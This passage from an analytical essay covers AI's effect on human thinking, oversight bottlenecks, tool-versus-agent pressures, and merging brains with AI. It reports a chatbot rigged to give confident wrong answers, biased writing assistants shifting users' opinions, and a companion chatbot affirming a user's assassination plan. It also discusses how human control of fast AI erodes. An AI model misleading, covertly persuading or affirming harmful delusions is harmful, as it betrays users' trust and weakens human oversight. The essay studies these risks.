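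In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with access to a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a confident explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right on puzzles where its answer was right, and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer four times out of five. They were also more confident overall than the people who worked alone, at 77 against 65 on a scale of 100.

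Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops working out an answer and adopts an AI system's with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but keeps control of the reasoning. Across their three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73 per cent of the time, and the researchers count all of these cases as surrender.

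That is probably too many, because the planted mistakes were the answers people tend to give on their own. Someone could settle on 10 cents, open the chatbot, and find that it gave the same answer. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence, because who had access to the chatbot and when it was wrong were both decided at random.

The same figures show why people might reasonably rely on a chatbot. If it is right a share *a* of the time, someone with access to it can expect to score 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) per cent. This exceeds 45.8 per cent whenever *a* is above about 0.36, assuming that people treat a worse chatbot in the same way. So even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But people's reliance depended worryingly little on whether the answer was right. When they consulted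 the chatbot, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

A second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of a 30-second limit on each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

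The third experiment was more encouraging. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

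*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI system almost always got wrong, and they note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. The bat-and-ball puzzle calls for similar caution, because current assistants seldom get such puzzles wrong. These experiments measure how people respond to an AI system's mistakes, but they don't show how often people will encounter such mistakes.

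### The essay study and its critics

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of reduced thinking by using scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. For three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Eighteen of the participants took part in a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used neither tool wrote with ChatGPT.

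According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called the result cognitive debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing, because it saves time now but creates more work later.

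The study received wide attention, but it was a preprint and its evidence is weak. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that such a design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they guarded against chance results. They also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. In the results section, they report that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group in the fourth session, but in the discussion they report the reverse.

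Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools. If every kind of outside help built up cognitive debt, the search engine users should have done worse. A low sense of ownership may also be accurate when ChatGPT has written much of the essay.

The study also can't show that the ChatGPT group's ability declined, because its members didn't write an unaided essay before they began using ChatGPT. An officer who can't quote a letter her assistant drafted hasn't learned its contents, but she may still be able to write a good letter.

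She could still be wrong about how much she has learned. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) expresses this error as a gap, G = Kᵖ − Kᵃ, where Kᵖ is what a person thinks she knows and Kᵃ is what she does know. In this model, fluent and reassuring answers raise Kᵖ, but only effort, such as explaining the matter in her own words, raises Kᵃ. She could therefore spend an afternoon reading summaries and feel well prepared for a meeting, then be unable to answer a question there. Adhikari has not yet tested the model on data, but Shaw and Nave's participants showed a similar rise in confidence even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

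### Opinions that move while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether AI changes people's beliefs without their noticing in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, that the researchers had set to suggest text either for or against social media. Posts written with the assistant moved towards its side, and so did the opinions their writers gave in a survey afterwards.

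Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same pattern in two larger experiments on other public issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about this beforehand or afterwards did not prevent the shift.

A test of unaided writing would have missed the change in opinions, because nobody became a worse writer. The change appeared only in a comparison of people who used different assistants. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they do not show whether the new opinions lasted. A changed opinion is not necessarily worse, since the assistant may have suggested a good argument. But someone who thinks she was only finishing her own sentence can't allow for the argument's source, as she could if she knew it came from an advertisement or a friend. A company could exploit this deliberately, but an assistant may also shift opinions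 in a direction that nobody intended.

### System 0

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3 for the AI system that a person consults. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, propose that AI systems sort and filter information before it reaches a person, and so shape what her intuition and deliberation work on. They call this System 0 because it comes before Systems 1 and 2.

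The officer consults System 3 when she asks whether an application is sound. System 0 operates earlier, when the assistant sorts 200 applications and puts 20 at the top of her screen. She may check every figure in those 20 and reason about them perfectly, but she won't find the best application that way if it is among the other 180.

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) uses this idea to argue that AI shapes trust and agency at a level that conventional oversight can't reach. This seems too strong, because even if the officer can't oversee the filter by introspection, another person can inspect what it leaves out. Each month, the charity could have somebody read ten of the hidden applications, chosen at random, and compare them with the ones at the top.

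Filtering is also much older than AI. Secretaries decide which letters reach a manager, and editors decide what goes on a front page. But AI can filter differently for each person, and can filter nearly everything they read. It may also narrow the ideas people have when they try to be original. *PAUSE* describes a 2024 study in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid, and often copied elements from the AI images. That is suggestive, but System 0 is still mainly a proposal about where to look for AI's influence. To test it, researchers would have to vary what a system shows people and measure what they then fail to consider.

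### Delusions that a person and a chatbot build together

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling a companion chatbot named Sarai about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains in *Star Wars*. The chatbot affirmed this belief and assured him his plan could work. He then went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

People often say that an AI system hallucinates when it produces a falsehood, which its user may then believe. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, calls this hallucinating *at* us, and argues that people can also hallucinate *with* AI. She draws on distributed cognition. When a long-married couple recall a holiday together, each adds details and corrects the other, and the resulting memory belongs wholly to neither of them. They also assure each other that it happened that way. Osler thinks a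 delusion can likewise form across a person and a chatbot.

A false belief can start with the chatbot, if someone relies on its false statements to remember or plan, or with the person, if the chatbot affirms and elaborates what he already believes. A notebook could have stored Chail's plans, but it could not have told him they were good. Osler argues that a chatbot is unusually seductive because it is both a tool for thinking and something like a companion who agrees.

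Osler claims that Chail's exchange with the chatbot became part of his delusional thinking, so that the delusion's content and its hold on him developed between him and the chatbot. Saying that the chatbot *caused* the delusion fits the case badly, because it implies that the chatbot's replies produced a false belief that Chail then held by himself, but he brought the belief to the conversation. An investigator who accepts Osler's claim would read the whole conversation and not only look for false sentences from the chatbot.

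The objection about coupling and constitution applies here too. Adams and Aizawa could say that the chatbot encouraged a delusion that remained entirely in Chail's head, as a flattering friend might. If the delusion faded after the chatbot was taken away, it would be hard to tell whether it had lost encouragement or one of its parts. Osler instead holds that thinking can be distributed to a greater or lesser degree. On either account, a chatbot that agrees with everything is dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality, but a single case can't show whether Chail would have acted without the chatbot.

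### Writing, calculators and the habit of checking

Similar fears are old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. People probably did memorise less, but writing made science and law possible on a scale that memory could not support. People later began to do much of their arithmetic on pocket calculators. Defenders of extended cognition can say that these skills now belong to the person and the tool together, and that testing people without pen or calculator misses what they gained.

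Gutoreva and colleagues accept much of this history, but argue that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. They think the risk comes from unstructured delegation, in which people hand over evaluation entirely. Some evidence from mathematics teaching supports the distinction. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, learners spent much less time on the problems that AI could do for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines brought no such decline because they left the reasoning to the student.

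This is a good reason not to assume that AI will turn out like the calculator. But schools had years to decide when pupils should put calculators away, and they kept teaching arithmetic. Some of the harm from AI may come from the lack of similar arrangements.

In his 2025 paper on generative AI, Clark says people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of checking their tools' output and knowing when to trust it. He also notes that human Go players began to make more original moves after AI programs had surpassed them. The players had a stronger system to learn from, but they still had to play without it, and they could tell from every game whether they had improved.

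*Think Before You Accept* (2026), a paper on students' use of AI writing suggestions, argues that the aim should be selective reliance, which means following good advice more often than bad, and not simply less reliance. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people without payment or feedback followed the chatbot's right answers only about 8 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. With payment and feedback, the difference was 34.5 points, so people can check a chatbot's answers much better than they usually do.

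The participants had favourable conditions, however. Anyone who doubted that the ball costs 10 cents could check by adding up the prices, and participants heard immediately whether they were right. The grants officer may wait three years to learn whether a project succeeded, and she will never learn what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Checking becomes harder still when the system is more capable than its user. She will often be wrong when she overrides it, and its mistakes may be too rare to keep her alert. If the assistant is wrong about one application in 100, she has to check about 300 chosen at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, she has to check about 3,000. These figures assume that she would recognise a mistake, which is less likely if the assistant knows more about charity finance than she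 does.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which students who delegate their thinking to AI become less able to think alone, and so delegate more. More senior students, and those with more experience of AI, did not automatically use it more responsibly. The researchers ask how students can be expected to regulate their use of AI if using it weakens the abilities they need to do so.

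People can still check a more capable system's work when a good answer is easier to verify than to find, as Claude's construction was for Knuth. The officer can likewise confirm that a charity is on the public register, or telephone the youth theatre. But she has no similar way to check advice about which of two sound projects will matter more in ten years.

Even if she doesn't outperform the assistant, she could write down her own view of some applications before seeing its view, and handle a random tenth of them without it. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors who gave their view before seeing the AI's and those who gave it after, but they did not measure how much skill doctors would retain after several years. Working alone on some applications would give her practice and a record of her judgements to compare with later ones. If she began to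 favour youth theatres, she could see from the record when the change happened, but she would still have to decide whether the assistant had persuaded her or just worn her down.

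## Will people equipped with AI keep pace with AI working alone?

Someone who has lost a skill to an AI system may still achieve far more with the system than she did without it. Some writers take this as a reason to worry less about superintelligence. People who warn about it often compare a future AI system with an unaided human, but people will also have AI, and each advance in AI could make them more capable. On this view, the right comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

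### The argument from externalised intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, gave an early version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still, and so on. Chollet doubted this could happen because he thought most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in a civilisation's language, books, tools and institutions. If so, a brilliant machine working alone could no more transform its own abilities than a brilliant person could.

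History gives this some support. Shanahan (2012) notes in *Satori Before Singularity* that people developed agriculture, conquered many diseases and sent robots to Mars with little sign of genetic change in their brains. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

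The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, and expect it to change the world profoundly but gradually. Instead of intelligence, they prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can alter the planet's climate, so in a sense they are superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, although their bodies hardly differ. AI is now one of the tools that give people this power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help.

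Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions, mainly where speed matters, as in chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like this. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole system. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, predicts that both forecasts will turn out to be wrong. That would considerably weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a system that was much better than people at both tasks could use these abilities to gain power.

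The fear of losing control, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, is that more capable AI systems will gain power and then use it against human interests. Alignment research tries to prevent the second step, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining the power in the first place.

They have since revised or clarified parts of this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison, and that AI systems able to improve their own design would still face external limits. Narayanan gives an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers. New medical treatments need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years however clever the drug's designer is.

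In the same talk, Narayanan describes a race between people who have AI and AI systems acting alone. He believes people can make sure they win, but says this is not guaranteed, and that his framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as rapid self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. This position is more modest than the one in the 2025 essay, since a race is possible only if AI could, in some useful sense, be ahead of people who have AI.

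### What extended cognition adds to the argument

The argument has four steps:

- People owe most of their power to culture and tools.
- AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes its users more powerful.
- People with AI will therefore do at least as well as AI alone.
- People who do at least as well as AI alone will stay in control of it.

The first two steps require only that people use tools. A farmer ploughs the same field with a tractor whether or not the tractor is part of her, and a defender of embedded cognition can accept both steps. Extended cognition matters only for a stronger description, such as Narayanan's that improvements in AI are improvements in human intelligence. Someone who rejects extended cognition would say that improvements in AI improve what people can do. The two would disagree about where a person ends, but they could make the same forecast about whether people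 with AI will keep pace with AI working alone.

Extended cognition also does little to support the third and fourth steps, which are the doubtful ones. If speed does not matter, the third step is easy to satisfy, because a person with AI can match the AI system by accepting whatever it produces. But a chess player who accepts every suggested move has no influence over the game. If the danger is that people will lose their influence over what happens, matching a machine in this way does not make them safer.

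The second step has a problem too, because AI systems can also use tools. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, criticised Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One difficulty for his argument is that a civilisation's tools help only those who can use them. A chimpanzee that grows up next to a library does not become a scholar, so brains must matter as well as books. Language models have learned from much of what people have written, and AI agents can now operate many of the same programs as people. Machines can therefore use part of the knowledge and tools that people have built up, and that part no longer gives people an advantage over them.

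Tools may also be unable to make up for every difference between minds. Shanahan imagines an AI system that is superior to people in a way that making human-level minds faster, larger or more numerous could not reproduce. He is concerned with a particular philosophical limitation, not military or commercial strength. But if other differences of this kind are possible, people might be able to use such a system without being able to understand what it was doing for them.

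### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

The third step fails if the human part of the work adds nothing, slows the work down, or disappears. Experiments on synergy have shown that the human part can add nothing or even do harm. A person can also slow the work down even when their contribution is valuable.

Suppose the grants officer spends nine hours reading a batch of applications and writing a report on them, then one hour checking the report. An AI system takes over the reading and writing and does them 100 times faster, in 5.4 minutes, but she still needs an hour for the check. The whole job now takes 65.4 minutes, so it is only about nine times faster, and her check takes up 92 per cent of that time.

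Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If *h* is the share of the original time that a person still needs, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes, and in the officer's case that limit is 10. The table shows what the charity would gain if the AI system also did the checking, at the same speed as the rest.

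| AI's speed on its part of the work | Whole job, if the officer checks it | Whole job, if AI also checks it | Gain from removing the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.9 times |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 100.9 times |

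The officer works equally well in every row, but keeping her slows the work by about a tenth in the first row and by a factor of a hundred in the last. When AI is only twice as fast as she is, even a small risk of an expensive mistake justifies her hour of review. As AI gets faster, the mistake has to be much more expensive or much more likely to justify that hour. A firm whose rivals have removed their reviewers must decide whether its customers will pay more, or wait longer, for work that a person has checked.

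The calculation concerns how long one job takes. The charity could handle more reports by hiring more reviewers, but it would have to pay them, and each report would still take an hour. The officer could also check only one report in ten. The work would then go about 53 times faster on average than it originally did, but nobody would read the other nine reports. Or she could try to speed up her own part, which some people hope brain implants will make possible.

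Narayanan uses similar arithmetic to reach a more cheerful conclusion. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI did it instantly, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. He argues that this is why companies still need software engineers. But the same figures give a company that wants more speed a reason to automate the other two thirds next. How long people remain necessary depends on whether AI can learn to do those parts and whether anyone insists that a person do them.

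### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that there is a general pressure to remove people, which comes from what users choose rather than from anything the AIs want. Gwern is criticising Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores and displays possible routes but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI, and a system that also carries out the plan an agent AI.

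Gwern's first reason for expecting agents to win is economic. People who ask for directions usually want to reach their destination and would be happy not to drive. In some markets, waiting for a person is also ruinous. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a share-trading program takes to reach each decision, better software can at most double its speed. Gwern adds that overseers who have lost their skill may cause more errors than they correct. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, some teams eventually lost because a human clicked on the wrong square.

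The second reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and when to stop can learn more from the same amount of computing. Claude, for example, would have made far slower progress on Knuth's problem if it had needed Stappers to approve and run each attempt. Gwern also gives a simple proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, and it can do better than a tool when acting helps.

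That proof assumes an agent that has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety. An agent may still delete the charity's records when it could safely have done nothing. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the economic consequences of two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents perform tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. RAND describes Tool World as the result of restricting AI, and Gwern's argument implies that it could hardly come about any other way.

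Narayanan and Kapoor, though optimistic, agree with part of this. They write that if a person must approve every decision an AI system makes, then in most cases either the person ends up approving decisions without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. Unlike Gwern, they think companies will keep control in other ways, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that governments can penalise companies that don't. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence.

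The example works well for cars, because a crash is visible and an authority can take a licence away. It is less reassuring where mistakes stay hidden, as when a grants fund rejects applicants unfairly. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies have unusually strong reasons to value speed. Gwern reports that the United States Air Force had such trouble recruiting enough drone pilots that operational pressure was slowly turning the human decision into a formality.

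### Programmers and AI laboratories in 2026

Programming provides an early test, because AI can already write code faster than people can review it. Programmers usually propose changes in pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes go into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set a "2x" mandate for work with AI. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

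The people who still reviewed AI-written changes do not seem to have become careless. These changes had a median of 66 lines, against 41 for other changes. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. The company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, but the evidence comes from only one company, and less human review does not necessarily mean worse software.

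Using AI to review code may not help developers keep up with it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This doesn't prove that AI review is useless, since the developers with the most to review may also have been the most likely to try it. Developers found AI review more helpful when the company gave them time and support for reviewing, when problems were dealt with before a change reached the reviewer, and when reviewers could save their attention for what mattered most, such as a program's design and purpose.

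AI laboratories have the same bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review now constrains Anthropic's programming, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Research is a harder test than programming because it includes deciding what is worth trying. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Also in September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that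 the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

Both laboratories measured themselves, and both benefit if investors think their systems are advancing quickly. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday, a total that includes any time agents spend on bad ideas. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this figure shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

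Even so, the figures support neither extreme. If more than half of the longer tasks needed help, people were still contributing something the agents lacked, but the other tasks succeeded without intervention. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a more recent claim by Chollet that AI "cannot operate without supervision". This now looks too strong for tasks of several hours, unless choosing the task counts as supervision. If Anthropic's figure is even roughly right, the share of research that people lead can shrink considerably within six months.

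Outside tests would be more convincing. Narayanan described one in his talk. His team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved but whose solution is not yet published, so the agents cannot look up the answer. The researchers who spent months on the problem can then judge what the agents produce.

### Setting goals at human speed

People can still control AI that works faster than they do. The charity's trustees may meet only four times a year, but they decide what the fund is for and can dismiss its director. People could have similar authority over AI systems that did nearly all the work. Narayanan compares this to the change from rowing boats to powered ships, whose crews no longer supply the force but still decide where to go.

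Others hope for something similar. In one of three futures that Anthropic has sketched, according to The Decoder, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that developers should aim for AI systems that are good at doing research with people, instead of systems that improve themselves alone, and that this is both safer and easier to achieve. Human researchers would then do more than approve results, but a laboratory that adopted this approach would still lose time waiting for them.

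To stay in charge of faster AI, people must first be able to say what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced a project knows how much work this takes. If the grants officer tells an agent to fund whatever helps the most young people, the agent has to decide whether a week of football helps as much as a year of tutoring. That is a decision about the fund's purpose, even if it looks like a detail. To stay in charge, she would have to make that decision herself, or at least find out that the agent had made it.

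She also needs time to act on what she finds. A careful review on Friday is worth little if the agent paid out the money on Monday. But if the agent can only prepare payments, and the bank holds them for a week, her review can still stop a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures, including reversible actions, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. These let a person intervene in a fast process without approving every step.

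Such measures take time or money, so competitors must not be able to win by leaving them out. A charity can impose a delay on itself fairly easily because applicants are used to waiting, but a trading firm probably cannot unless its rivals have to wait too. The same is true of AI laboratories, and Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI.

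Finally, the systems have to obey, or people must be able to make them stop. When trustees dismiss a director, the bank stops accepting her signature, even if she objects. Cutting off an AI agent's access to the charity's money would have to be equally dependable. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that controlling AI without first aligning it does not seem particularly hard. But in their essay, they base this confidence partly on the claim that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI. Their confidence therefore can't show that people will keep control if that claim is wrong.

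## Would joining brains to AI protect humanity from it?

People with ordinary tools might fall behind AI systems working alone. One response is to join brains to computers so closely that a human and an AI system form one agent. Several technologists want to do this, which they call merging, and some of them think it is humanity's best protection against superintelligence.

### The proposal to merge

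Sam Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, called a merger probably "our best-case scenario". Altman, who runs OpenAI, took it for granted that people would build machines cleverer than themselves unless they destroyed themselves first. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he reasoned, they will come into conflict. People could therefore serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out what a successful merger looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

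Altman used the word "merge" loosely enough to include both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media determines how they feel. These are odd examples to offer in favour of merging, since people are losing control in both. Altman admitted to getting extremely addicted to the internet.

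Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, writes that he did so to ensure that humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI systems that might go wrong. This is an argument about power, and it doesn't require humans and AI to become one, just as a country can arm itself to match a rival without wanting to unite with it.

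The AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix made the case again at the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver. He predicted that people would resist brain chips for a while, as they had resisted smartphones, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the talk, he compared the change to a merger of cells about two billion years ago, in which one partner became the mitochondria that supply complex cells with energy. Phoenix argued that separate things can stop competing and build a new whole, and that an AI that stays separate from people will end up replacing them.

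### Does merging leave only one side?

Altman and Phoenix rely on much the same reasoning. People and AI systems are separate parties that may have incompatible goals. Such parties come into conflict, and the more capable one will probably win. A merger would prevent this conflict by turning the two parties into one.

However, being separate does not by itself cause conflict. The grants officer and her colleague are separate, and they get on well because they want the same things for the fund. Altman says everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but a team is made up of separate members with compatible aims. AI systems could join such a team without anyone having surgery if developers had solved alignment. If they hadn't, people would have good reason to keep those systems out of their brains.

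A merger would also leave out many AI systems. Phoenix's comparison illustrates this, because most bacteria never merged with anything, and some of them still kill people whose cells run on mitochondria. A laboratory that wanted an AI system to work alone could still build one, and competition would give it reasons to. Governments might forbid this, but then the ban, not the implants, would keep people safe.

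Many people would be left out too. Even at a million operations a year, surgeons would need 8,000 years to reach today's eight billion people. Some people would refuse, and others would be too ill or too poor. Altman's reasoning about two species with the same ambition would then apply to merged and unmerged people. Phoenix seems to have seen this danger, since he warns, according to the summary, that people must stay united and that everyone must share the future. But he also expects people to accept implants because those who refuse will be unable to compete, and that pressure is a poor basis for unity.

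People who merged with AI could also fight one another. Two opposing generals wouldn't become allies by getting implants, and they may become more dangerous. Only merging every mind with every other would leave a single party, and then nobody would be outside it to notice its mistakes.

Finally, a merged agent could take on the AI's aims. Suppose a fault in training has made the officer's assistant favour projects with results that are easy to count. While it is separate from her, she can notice this and overrule it. If the two were joined so closely that its preferences felt like her own, she would prefer football coaching to youth theatre, and the conflict would end only because she had stopped objecting.

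The history of mitochondria is also a warning. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, but over time they lost most of their genes, many of which moved into the cell's nucleus, and they can no longer live alone. People who joined their brains to AI could likewise become the dependent partner, so the comparison is not necessarily comforting.

The argument is more persuasive if the AI part has no aims of its own and serves the person's, as Otto's notebook serves his. Supporters of merging also hope that a superintelligence tied to human thoughts and desires would carry human values further into the future than a separate one would. An AI system that could not work without a living brain would have a reason to keep that brain healthy, but only as long as the brain contributed something. In many experiments where an AI system was more accurate than people, their involvement made its results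 worse, so a merged agent that wanted to improve itself might start by ignoring its human part.

### What brain implants can do in late 2026

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Most implants companies are now testing read from the motor cortex, which controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand or speak, the motor cortex is still active, even though its signals never reach the muscles. Electrodes record this activity and software translates it.

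News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes how this works for the first participant in a trial by the company Paradromics, a 68-year-old woman whose disease makes her speech hard to understand. More than 400 electrodes record from the region of her brain associated with speaking. AI software recognises the patterns for individual sounds, such as "p", and combines the sounds into words and then sentences, which a computer reads aloud.

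Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The latest count in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) is 21 participants at the end of January 2026. The company is running trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, but no health authority has approved the device for general use. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the implant, although some threads pulled back from the brain of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh.

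In October 2026, Neuralink published preliminary results on restoring speech to people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), the participant reached this speed within the first week, and Neuralink called it comparable to ordinary conversation but published no direct comparison.

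According to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of published studies, an earlier implant was faster, reaching 78 words a minute, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. The review puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute and smartphone typing at 36.

The most convincing evidence that brain implants can be useful in everyday life comes from a man with ALS who used one at home for nearly two years with no researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he communicated almost two million words, averaging 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system decoded more than 99 per cent of them correctly. In daily life, he rated 92 per cent of the decoded sentences as at least mostly correct.

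Typing by thought is slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system in which people attempt the finger movements they would use on a keyboard. The faster of the two participants typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Tesla Mag reports speeds of up to 40 words a minute for Neuralink participants who typed by imagining moving their ten fingers.

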